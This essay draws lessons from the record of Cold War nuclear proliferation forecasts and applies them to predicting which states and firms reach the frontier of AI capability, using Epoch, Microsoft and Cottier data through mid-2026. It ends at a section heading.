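# Lessons from nuclear proliferation forecasting for predicting which states build frontier AI

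## What did nuclear forecasters predict, and what happened?

The United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945, the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. From then on, American intelligence agencies and scholars in several countries tried to predict which states would get them next, how soon, and how many nuclear powers there would eventually be. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a Brookings Institution survey of sixty years of these forecasts, found that most predicted far too many nuclear powers.

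People now make similar predictions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The predictions cover which states will have an organisation that can train such a model from scratch, and how far behind the leaders it will be. The nuclear forecasts can be checked against events, while most of the AI forecasts are too recent. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear weapons at the funder Longview Philanthropy, made the comparison in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. He wrote that many people assume powerful technologies always spread widely, but nuclear weapons did not.

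Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never declared its arsenal. A tenth state, South Africa, built six warheads and dismantled them in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil, in exchange for economic and security assistance. Seven states have built a bomb in the more than seventy years since Britain did.

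### What a bomb programme needs

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed. A state must therefore either enrich uranium or run a reactor that turns some of its uranium into plutonium, then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. Robichaud calls highly enriched uranium and plutonium the limiting factor for any weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, estimates that a warhead requires 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

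A state also needs a design that brings the material together fast enough to explode, and design knowledge did not stay secret for long. By the late 1950s American analysts already thought that nuclear know-how was spreading around the world. Civilian reactors spread too, partly through Atoms for Peace, a 1950s programme under which the United States shared nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Each reactor brought its owner somewhat closer to plutonium, whether or not anyone in the government wanted a weapon.

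A nuclear weapons program also needs aircraft or missiles to deliver the bombs. A 1963 US estimate put the cost of a plant for two plutonium bombs a year at $140 million to $180 million, or somewhat under $1 billion in 2005 dollars, plus $20 million to $30 million a year to run it. It warned that with modern bombers or missiles "costs rise steeply". A mid-level industrial economy could thus build a crude bomb, though not quickly. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61*, from September 1961, graded each candidate country on the separate requirements and stated that "a considerable time would elapse" between a decision to start and the first crude weapons.

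### Who made the forecasts

The US government's main forecasts were National Intelligence Estimates, joint judgements of the intelligence agencies that the CIA coordinated and circulated in secret. The State Department asked for one on proliferation in April 1957 and got it in June. Only three states had the bomb then, and officials called the question of which state would be next the "fourth country" problem. The phrase appears in the titles of the estimate and of the State Department's long submission to it, *OIR Contribution to NIE 100-6-57* (1957). France became the fourth country when it tested a bomb in February 1960. The term then became "Nth country" because nobody could say how many more would follow, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005), an annotated collection of the estimates of 1957 to 1967.

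Scholars and think tanks outside the government also published forecasts, without having seen the secret estimates. Politicians occasionally made forecasts too. The best known of these politicians, President Kennedy, had secret studies to draw on.

Three forecasts from these years come up again and again:

| Forecast | What the forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US estimate, June 1957 | Canada, France and Sweden able to make weapons within ten years from their own resources | France tested in 1960. Canada and Sweden never built a bomb |
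| National Planning Association, 1960 | Twelve states able to make two to four plutonium weapons each within about five years | France tested in 1960, China in 1964 and India in 1974. The other nine never built one |
| President Kennedy, March 1963 | Perhaps 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, if there was no test ban | Six by 1970 and seven by 1975, counting Israel's undeclared weapons and India's 1974 test |

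### The 1957 estimate

The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Production in Fourth Countries* (1957), a memorandum from the month before the full estimate, assessed states' ability to build a bomb separately from their desire for one. It estimated that Canada could have a weapon within a year of deciding to build one, France in 1958 and Sweden in 1961, all from native resources. West Germany would need up to five years from a decision, provided it could get high-grade uranium. India, Italy, Czechoslovakia and East Germany could build one only by "extraordinary efforts". China, Australia, Israel and Poland lacked some of the requirements and would need significant help from abroad.

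On intentions the list was much shorter. Only France, Sweden and possibly China were seriously considering a weapons programme at the official level.

The analysts then predicted what these governments would do unless something deterred them. They expected France to start a programme within a year or so and Sweden around 1961. If France went ahead alone, West Germany was "almost certain" to follow. China would almost certainly seek a programme within the decade, and Japan probably would. They were right about France and China and wrong about Sweden, West Germany and Japan, although the Swedish military did run a covert weapons research programme for years. Separating intention from ability was not enough, because the analysts still had to guess the intentions, and they overestimated how many of these governments would seek weapons.

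The ranking by ability also did badly. Canada ranked at the top but never decided to build weapons, while Israel and China ranked at the bottom and had them within about ten years. The ranking counted only native resources, so it left out foreign help. China had help from the Soviet Union in the early stages, and Israel is generally believed to have had help from France.

One prediction in the final June estimate did hold up. It was that "an increasing number of countries" would almost certainly get nuclear weapons over the next decade, and France, China and Israel did. The prediction named no countries and gave no figure, so it was hard to get wrong and not much use to anyone planning for a particular country.

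### The 1960 list

The National Planning Association, a research body in Washington, published *The Nth Country Problem and Arms Control* in 1960. Yusuf considers it the most systematic work of the period and says that, apart from its 1961 update, no other public study explained the basis for its projections. The study scored countries on indices of technical and industrial capability and sorted them into tiers. The top tier had twelve members: Belgium, Canada, China, Czechoslovakia, France, East Germany, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. The study concluded that each could produce a few plutonium weapons in five years.

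Of the twelve countries, only France, China and India have tested a weapon. France's test hardly counts as a forecasting success, because it came in the same year as the study. China tested within the five years, and India tested after fourteen years.

The forecast had two further tiers below the twelve. By its assessment, eight states, including Australia, Denmark, Poland and Yugoslavia, had the money and political will but too few technical people. None of them built a bomb. Six more had the technical capacity but lacked the money: Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Spain and South Africa. Of these, only South Africa built a bomb. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were in none of the tiers.

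Four of the 26 countries named built nuclear weapons, and three of the later nuclear states were missing from the list. The ranking was somewhat informative, since three of the twelve top-tier countries built them, compared with one of the fourteen lower down. But a prediction that every top-tier country would build them would have been wrong three times out of four.

The paper listed twelve states that could build a bomb. To forecast whether a state will have one by a given date, multiply the probability that it is able to build one, the probability that it decides to if it is able, and the probability that the project then succeeds in time. Suppose, for illustration, that all twelve states were able, half of them decided to build, and half of those finished in time. Only three would have bombs, even though the list contained no errors. All twelve would have bombs only if every government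 decided to build and every project succeeded in time.

Some people believed that every government able to build a bomb would choose to. In March 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it physically could. Only a handful of states had the ability at the time, so the claim rested on very few cases. By the CIA's estimate it was also already false, because Canada had been a year away from a bomb since at least 1957 and had not moved to build one.

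The missing countries show a weakness in the multiplication. It treats a state's ability as settled before the state decides whether to build a bomb, but a determined government can acquire the ability by spending money or with a patron's help. Pakistan is the clearest case. No one would have put it on a list of industrially capable states in 1960, but its leaders later decided that they had to have the bomb, and China is believed to have helped them substantially. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who later became prime minister, spoke of his people eating "grass or leaves" if necessary. So a capability list can include states that never want the bomb and miss states that want it but can't build it yet.

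In 1962 two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, made a better-built table. For each of ten countries, it gave the date when the country could build a bomb, a note on the national mood, and a note on its general position. Canada's date was 1957, but its position was "hostile to national force". The three countries on the table that went on to build a bomb were China, whose mood they marked as nuclear, and India and Israel, which they described as creating an option. They also marked the mood of West Germany as nuclear, and it never built one, but the political notes were still a far better guide than the dates to which countries would build. Beaton and Maddox did not follow their own notes, however. They cited India and Israel, along with Sweden and Canada, as states that could build a bomb but had chosen not to, and expected this to continue.

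### What Kennedy said

The best-known forecast in the literature comes from a press conference on 21 March 1963, when a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that by 1970, "unless we are successful", there might be "10 nuclear powers instead of 4", and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He added that a president in the 1970s could face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

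Yusuf reports Kennedy's forecast as a prediction of 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, but in the transcript "10 nuclear powers instead of 4" is a total, which makes six newcomers by 1970, and the later figures are most naturally read as totals too. The forecast was also conditional on the test-ban talks failing, and they partly succeeded. Later in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Kennedy was also arguing for the treaty, so he had good reason to emphasize the worst outcome.

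Even when interpreted generously, the figures were too high. By 1970 five states had tested a weapon and a sixth, Israel, had one in secret. India's test in 1974 brought the total to seven, compared with Kennedy's figure of 15 or 20.

President Kennedy's own intelligence agencies disagreed with him, and their forecast proved more accurate. In June 1963, three months after his press conference, they completed *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (The Black Vault, one of several declassified versions), which assessed the "capabilities and intentions" of further countries. It gave eight of them special scrutiny and concluded that "there will not be widespread proliferation" over the next ten years. Only China and Israel got the bomb in that period. The agencies reached the same conclusion in October 1964, days after the first Chinese test, in *Prospects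 for a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Over the Next Decade* (Wilson Center, 1964).

Writing forty-five years later, Yusuf treats the June 1963 estimate as a repeat of a memorandum that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent Kennedy that February. The countries named largely overlap, but the memorandum warned that eight countries might go nuclear, while the estimate examined eight countries and expected little proliferation.

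### What Yusuf's survey found

Errors of that kind do not change Yusuf's main result, which depends on counting. He found that there would be at least 19 nuclear powers if every state that any forecaster had ever ranked among the top suspects had built a bomb. Most of the suspects never started a weapons programme. Sweden, Japan and West Germany were the worst misses, because forecasters had at one time or another treated a bomb in each of them as inevitable.

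He also points out that every state that went nuclear had appeared on somebody's list beforehand. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because with enough long lists, nearly every plausible country will be on one. The 1960 study shows how many builders a single careful list could miss.

Some forecast dates were too early and others too late. In 1946 American analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, but it came in 1949. In 1957 they thought China was more than ten years away from a bomb, when it was seven. Analysts writing in 1966 expected India to test the following year, but it did not test until 1974. A few dates were good, such as the 1960 estimate that China would test between 1962 and 1964. Forecasts of *how many* states would get the bomb were clearly biased towards too many, but forecasts of *when* show no such simple bias, so adding a few years to each date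 would not have fixed them.

Yusuf found that independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies, at least until the mid-1960s, when the agencies became as pessimistic. His most extreme example is Beaton, who thought in 1966 that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Yusuf calls this figure little more than conjecture. Beaton named 24 countries as future nuclear states, but only two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, ever built a weapon.

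Yusuf's survey drew on declassified American documents and writing in English, so it omits Soviet and Chinese forecasts, and most American estimates from after the Cold War were still secret. He judged the tone of forecasts by reading them. Scoring them would have been hard, since few gave probabilities and a phrase like "could produce" makes only a weak claim. Some of the famous overestimate therefore comes from later readers, who mistook lists of states able to build a bomb for predictions that they would. The warnings may also have encouraged the policies that kept the number of nuclear states down, in which case the forecasters were less wrong than they look. But Healey and Beaton meant their forecasts as predictions, as did the CIA analysts who thought a West German bomb was almost certain to follow a French one.

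Some forecasters were more accurate. In *Predicting Proliferation* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, who admits he sometimes joined the alarmists himself, credits George Quester and Lewis Dunn with better records. Quester argued in 1973 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, might rally most of the world to abstain. Dunn wrote in 1982 that sensible policy could keep proliferation slow and limited. Krepon chose them with hindsight, however, and Dunn had earlier made an alarming forecast. In 1977 he and William Overholt sketched five chains of countries that might go nuclear in reaction to one another. One chain ran through Japan, the Philippines, Indonesia, Australia, West Germany, Italy and Spain, none of which has built a bomb.

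Yusuf argues that the forecasts were so high mainly because forecasters gave too much weight to technical capacity and too little to whether a government wanted the weapon. He also found that alarm rose sharply after shocks such as China's 1964 test and India's 1974 test, so forecasters may have read too much into single events. They may also have underestimated organisational difficulty, which gets little attention in his survey. Problems with management, hiring, politics or the transfer of skills can sink a project even when it has the money, equipment and knowledge it needs.

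## Which states and firms have reached the AI frontier, and who predicted it?

A country's first nuclear test has a date, and other governments can usually detect it. No comparable event marks a country's arrival at the AI frontier, which moves every few months when a new best model appears. Counting the states at the frontier, or checking an old forecast, therefore requires defining what counts as reaching it. Depending on the definition, between one and seven states were at the frontier in late 2025.

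### What counts as reaching the frontier

The bar for reaching the frontier can stay fixed or move with the best model. Ben Cottier used a fixed bar in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, late 2022). He counted a text-predicting model as "GPT-3-like" if its training took at least 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations). OpenAI's GPT-3, published in May 2020, took about three times that. The number of states that have passed a fixed bar can only rise. With a moving bar, a state counts only while its best model is within some number of months of the world's best, so it drops out if its developers stop improving their models.

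Nuclear forecasters used a fixed threshold for counting a state as a nuclear power, and they hardly had to think about it. France's test in 1960 made it a nuclear power, although the United States had tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb in 1952.

For AI, the choice of threshold makes a large difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. By the end of 2025, American, Chinese and French firms had all passed GPT-4's score, but the Chinese firms were still about five points short of GPT-5's and the French firm Mistral was about fifteen short.

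A fixed bar suits questions about misuse, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous after better models appear. For questions about military or economic advantage, which depends on who is ahead, a moving bar is better.

The next choice is whether the state's developers must train the model from scratch. Anyone can download a model with open weights (its parameters, published for all to use) and adapt it. Cottier thought that by late 2022 hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a GPT-3-like model on their own set-up, while only well-funded companies and their partners had trained one. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine similarly inherited Soviet warheads they had not built themselves. Forecasters usually want to know whether a state could also make the next model, so the stricter test of training from scratch suits them better. Cottier's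 test for replicating a model was stricter still, requiring the developer to start from random values, use the same architecture, and come within 2 per cent of the original on the same benchmarks.

Governments built every nuclear bomb, but companies build most AI models. Scientific American reported that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, up from 60 per cent in 2023 and under 20 per cent before 2006. If a state counted as reaching the frontier only when its government ran the project, there might well be no such states. In 2022 Cottier knew of no GPT-3-like model that a state laboratory had built alone, though he thought it plausible that an intelligence agency secretly had one.

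Google DeepMind is the main difficulty in counting firms by country, because its headquarters are in London and its owner is in California. Epoch lists its models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Its Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154, above the 152 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released a month later. If Google DeepMind counts as British, Britain had one of the best models in the world that winter; otherwise, it was more than half a year behind. Epoch's headline finding that American developers made every frontier model since 2023 holds only if Google DeepMind counts as American.

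### Microsoft's count of seven states

In late 2025 Microsoft's think tank, the AI Economy Institute, published a ranking of states by their best model. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200. Waters (2026), in *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist*, listed how far each one's best model was behind the frontier, which was then GPT-5:

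| State | Months behind | States at or within this distance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 1 |
| China | 5.3 | 2 |
| South Korea | 5.9 | 3 |
| France | 7.0 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 | 5 |
| Canada | 7.8 | 6 |
| Israel | 11.6 | 7 |

With a limit of six months, three states are at the frontier. With eight months there are six, and with twelve there are seven. South Korea passes the six-month limit by about three days, and Canada passes the eight-month limit by about six. The estimates cannot be that precise, so a cautious reader would treat South Korea as borderline at six months, and Britain and Canada as borderline at eight.

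The Asia Business Daily's *Exaone 4.0 Just Six Months Behind GPT-5* described how Microsoft measured each country's distance from the AI frontier. Microsoft took scores on seven benchmarks of coding, knowledge and similar skills from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It then compared each country's best model with an earlier leading model that had similar scores. China's best, the September 2025 version of DeepSeek V3.1, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3, which was released 5.3 months earlier, in April 2025.

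The figure is the time between two past releases, but it is easy to misread as the time a country needs to catch up with GPT-5. CTech's *Israel among global AI leaders, Microsoft report*, for instance, described Israel's best model, Jamba Large 1.7 from AI21 Labs, as "only 11.6 months behind OpenAI's GPT-5". The model performed about as well as the leading models had 11.6 months before its release. The figure doesn't show when, or whether, AI21 Labs would reach GPT-5's level.

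The result also depends on whether the lag is measured from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it to developers four months later. Measured from the announcement, DeepSeek's lag grows from about five months to about nine, and China fails the eight-month limit as well as the six-month one. The release date is reasonable for comparing what the public could use, but the announcement date is more accurate for comparing what each firm could build, because OpenAI already had the model by then.

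The ranking also depends on which test is used. On Epoch's index, an August version of DeepSeek V3.1 scores 139 and o3 scores 147, and their uncertainty ranges do not overlap, so Epoch would not call them a match. The top Chinese model on the index that summer was the "thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3, at 145, so a different company would have represented China. Microsoft's table has one model per country, so changing that model can shift the country's place. South Korea's place depended on LG's Exaone 4.0, which has only 32 billion parameters, against 175 billion for GPT-3 five years earlier. Its good score is impressive for such a small model, but it doesn't show much about whether a Korean firm could run a training project on the leaders' scale.

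Microsoft also described the gap between countries as narrowing. Its later edition, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (May 2026), covered how many people use AI, coding tools and programmers' jobs, but did not update the table because it did not rank countries by their best model. The countries that use AI most are not necessarily those that build it. The United Arab Emirates ranked first in use, with 70.1 per cent of working-age people, but was not among the seven builders. The United States ranked 21st in use, with 31.3 per cent. Headlines about how fast AI is spreading usually refer to use, not to how many states can make a frontier model.

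### Where firms and states stood by mid-2026

Epoch publishes its scores model by model, with an uncertainty range for each, and this makes it a better source than Microsoft's table for following the leaders over time. These were some of the leading firms' models on its index at the end of 2025:

| Firm | Country in Epoch's list | Model and release | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
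| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 154 | 152–159 |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 152 | 149–157 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 150 | 147–152 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4, July 2025 | 147 | 145–149 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | 145 | 140–153 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 145 | 143–147 |
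| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 145 | 141–147 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3, May 2025 | 135 | 125–136 |

Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Under a six-month limit, China may have entered and left the frontier group several times, and whether it qualified in a given month depends on which Chinese model had just come out.

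The American firms released higher-scoring models in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI later scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, at 161, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155. Meta had not been in the leading group at the end of 2025, but Muse Spark outscored every model in the table above. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, released in June 2026, scored 150, the level GPT-5 had reached ten months earlier.

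The ten-month lag is longer than the average of seven, which doesn't fit well with a narrowing gap, but one coding model from one Chinese firm is too little evidence to settle the question. The model's uncertainty range is also wide, from 147 to 156. The low end would put it level with o3, which was 14 months old, and the high end with Claude Opus 4.7, which was only a few months old. Measurement error could therefore determine whether a forecast of China being "within eight months" in June 2026 is judged correct.

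The size of the gap depends on the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and the votes determine each model's Elo rating. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, with Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. In the usual Elo formula, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes. Anthropic should therefore win about 58 per cent of votes against Alibaba, which it leads by 54 points, and about 61 per cent against DeepSeek, which it leads by 79. By this measure the Chinese firms are very close, though voters may not notice differences that only show up in hard tasks.

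Tests of long tasks suggest a larger gap. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* cited an evaluation by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR found that the November 2025 version of Kimi K2, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 58 minutes. That was about as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier, whereas Epoch's index put the Kimi model about seven months behind. The commenter also cited ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle benchmark on which a Kimi model from January 2026 scored below xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025.

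By mid-2026, the United States met a strict six-month rule for being at the frontier. Britain also met it if Google DeepMind counts as British, and China sometimes did. The leading firms are easier to identify than the states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were at or near the top of both Epoch's index and the Arena leaderboard, xAI was level with them on Arena, and Meta had joined them on Epoch's index.

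### How GPT-3 spread

Cottier's study is the most careful account of how one frontier model, GPT-3, spread to other developers. He examined nine language models, including GPT-3. Seven were GPT-3-like by his definition, and he included the other two, which were clearly weaker, because they were informative in other ways. He estimated each project's training compute, cost and team size, and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts.

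DeepMind created a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. DeepMind was a London company owned by Google, so if models are assigned to countries by their developer's location, Britain overtook the United States in seven months. Hardly anyone outside the company knew, because DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, 19 months after GPT-3. Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner, and that OpenAI had held back GPT-3 for about four months. By that estimate, DeepMind created Gopher about 11 months after OpenAI could have published GPT-3.

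The first equally good model that outsiders could obtain came 23 months after GPT-3. Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022 as a deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, and researchers could download it if Meta approved them. It only just met Cottier's standard for "equally good", with accuracy about 2 per cent lower on average over 14 benchmarks. In January 2023 he added a note that both OPT-175B and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project, were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. A true match therefore probably took longer than 23 months.

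The price fell a lot in those two years. Cottier estimated that the compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million, compared with $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including experiments and failed attempts, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. The core team had 25 people for GPT-3 and 11 for OPT-175B. Most of the saving came from better chips, since Nvidia's A100 could be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI had used. Published research and free software also helped. DeepMind researchers then found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which Cottier thought would cut the cost by another factor of three.

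He concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle for those who followed, and machine-learning expertise the next biggest. In the average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, though his interval ran from 3 to 81 times. Data was cheap by comparison. Money and skill could partly replace each other. He estimated that only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute. With about $10 million, a developer had room for more mistakes, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would be enough.

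EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers, also tried and failed to replicate GPT-3. Its best model at the time, GPT-NeoX-20B, used about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and performed significantly worse. Cottier estimated that the lack of open code had delayed the group by about two months and the lack of a ready dataset by about four weeks, while OpenAI's published settings had saved it about a month. These effects were small compared with that of having too little compute.

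Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and compute to train a GPT-3-like model. According to Cottier, they hadn't done so because they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models improve as they get larger. They went ahead after OpenAI showed them. He ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that sped up the other projects most, ahead of donated compute and free software. The nuclear capability lists had a similar problem. A list of organisations able to build GPT-3 in 2019 would have included Google and DeepMind, but it couldn't have been used to predict when either would decide to build it.

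Cottier warned that many of the study's estimates could be off by a factor of ten, and that he was generalising from a few cases. GPT-3 may also have spread unusually slowly. Smaller companies released products similar to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 within months of its announcement in April 2022. One of these products, Stable Diffusion, needed only about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute.

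Anyone who had taken 23 months as the normal time for a follower to catch up would have forecast too slow a spread, since the Chinese lag since 2023 has never exceeded 14 months. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability has kept falling. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek's V3 model took about a sixth of the compute of GPT-4 and scored higher. But frontier models now take much more compute to train. Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 1,500 times GPT-3. GPT-3's level became easier to reach every year while the current frontier became harder to reach, so a forecast that does not specify which it means could be right about one and wrong about the other.

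### Cottier's stated confidence

Cottier attached probabilities to many of his claims, which the nuclear forecasters seldom did. Some of these claims describe the situation when he was writing, and others are predictions.

| Claim | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In the two years after May 2020, only companies working on machine learning with more than $10 million, or partnerships that included one, had publicly developed GPT-3-like models | 85% | Describes the past, so not a forecast |
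| On 15 November 2022 nobody could immediately download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3 | 90% | Probably right |
| Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would on average publish their language model results less openly than in the previous three years | 70% | Right |
| Google would open-source fewer of its best-performing language models | 65% | Right |
| Publication, replication and small improvements were the main ways GPT-3-like models spread, more than theft | 80% | Hard to check, since thieves hide |
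| If leading researchers started private talks on the risks of disclosure, top laboratories would publish one less major insight a year | 20% | Conditional on talks, so not scorable |

The claim about November 2022 seems more likely to be correct now than when he made it, because he later lowered his assessment of the open models that came closest. Another candidate, GLM-130B from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu, was probably better than GPT-3, but users needed approval to get its weights.

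The prediction about publishing came true quite clearly. All the developers in his case studies had published their architecture and training details, but Epoch's late 2025 list marks the training compute of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "unknown". OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, but neither was its best model. Google likewise gives away its smaller Gemma models and sells access to the stronger Gemini models.

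A Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the 65 per cent forecast scores 0.12, for an average of about 0.11. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Two forecasts are far too few to show skill, and both are about secrecy. Cottier's summary has no probability for how many states or firms would catch up, which is the question the nuclear forecasters got wrong.

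### Other forecasts of AI's spread

AI has no well-known forecast like the National Planning Association's 1960 list, which named countries and set a five-year deadline. Most predictions about AI are about firms or numbers of models, or are made in passing.

In June 2023, an investor in India asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether a small Indian team with about $10 million could build something substantial. Altman said it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI at training foundation models, but that they should try anyway. He has been right about India so far, since no Indian model was in Microsoft's top 200 in late 2025. His remark would have been too pessimistic about newcomers in general. xAI, founded that same year, was at the top of the field two years later, although it had billions of dollars rather than ten million.

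xAI's rise also counts against the common argument that training costs would leave only a few firms in the race. Artificial Analysis' *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) saw "no signs of consolidation". xAI had joined OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the top, and more than a dozen other developers, mostly Chinese, were only months behind. In 2022 Cottier had named the top three as Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Google and DeepMind have since merged, and two of the four leaders in Stanford's figures for March 2026, Anthropic and xAI, were not on his list. If "a few firms" means the number at the very top, the argument looks about right, even though the names changed. If it means that the others would give up, it erred low. Without a number and a date it can't be scored properly.

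At least one prediction looks too optimistic. In November 2025 Lim Woohyung, president of LG AI Research, told The Asia Business Daily that Microsoft's estimate of a 5.9-month gap meant a Korean model with GPT-5's performance "could emerge" within six months, or by May 2026. He treated a past gap between releases as a forecast. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, from China, which Microsoft ranked ahead of South Korea, matched GPT-5 on Epoch's index only in June. But "could emerge", like "could produce" in the nuclear estimates, states only a possibility, so even a miss would not strictly have proved him wrong.

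Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is closer to a proper forecast. It projects how many models will exceed certain amounts of training compute by 2028, and the results again depend heavily on how the threshold is set. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster each year, while the number within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date stays roughly level. Nobody can score the forecast before the end of 2028, and it counts models, so one company can add several to the total.

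FutureSearch, a forecasting company, predicted in 2026 that Microsoft itself would not be one of the top four laboratories that year, though it expected Microsoft to have a strong model at the back of the leading group. The forecast can be checked at the end of the year, provided that people agree on how to rank the laboratories.

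## Does having the money, chips and engineers predict who builds?

In 1960, Denis Healey claimed that no country able to build the bomb had resisted doing so. The claim was flawed because countries that had the ability but didn't use it were much harder to identify than those that had proved it by building a bomb.

In a June 1963 estimate, American intelligence agencies listed eight states with the money and industry to build and deliver a nuclear bomb within ten years. They believed that only China had started and that Israel probably would. For the other six, they estimated how long each would need once it decided to build a bomb, and explained why it might never decide to. The CIA released a fuller version of the estimate in 2026, in response to a request from the archive The Black Vault.

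### Why able states held back

Canada was the closest to a bomb. It had worked with the United States and Britain on atomic energy during the war, it produced more uranium than any non-communist country except the United States, and three of its reactors were making plutonium. It lacked only a plant to separate the plutonium and the research to design a weapon. The analysts thought it could test a device one to two years after deciding to, and wrote that it "has remained out by choice". All its political parties opposed a national bomb, most of the public agreed with them, and cost was another argument against it.

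Sweden needed two to three years to build a bomb. Its government had indicated several times that it was about to decide whether to build one, and each time it put the decision off. The analysts called the outcome uncertain and thought it would depend largely on how many other countries got the bomb and what that meant for Swedish neutrality.

West Germany needed four to five years to build a bomb and had spent about $385 million on nuclear programmes between 1956 and 1962, more than any other state without one. But it had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory, its public opposed them, and it had nowhere to test. Its government also knew that a weapons programme would anger its allies and provoke the Soviet Union. Japan needed five to six years, but the analysts thought it was too reluctant to start within the decade and expected it to keep relying on American protection.

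Protection by an ally comes up repeatedly in these estimates. According to Yusuf, analysts in 1960 concluded that European states capable of building nuclear weapons would refrain as long as American guarantees remained credible. Analysts in 1963 added that German interest would rise if Germans began to doubt that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend them. West Germany's interest in a bomb thus depended partly on its trust in American protection, which no index of German industry could measure.

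Guarantees don't explain every case. Sweden was neutral and had none, yet it did not build a bomb. France was in NATO and built one anyway. The analysts thought it did so mainly because President de Gaulle wanted prestige and the leadership of a Europe less dependent on America. Rostow (1964) argued in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, a memorandum written a month after China's first test, that the United States had to study the particular factors affecting each government's decision. The official analysts had been saying something similar since at least 1961, when the Office of the Historian's estimate described political, psychological and military considerations as a profound influence. They did not believe Healey's rule. It was harder to turn a judgement about motives into a forecast about named countries.

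### McNamara's eight

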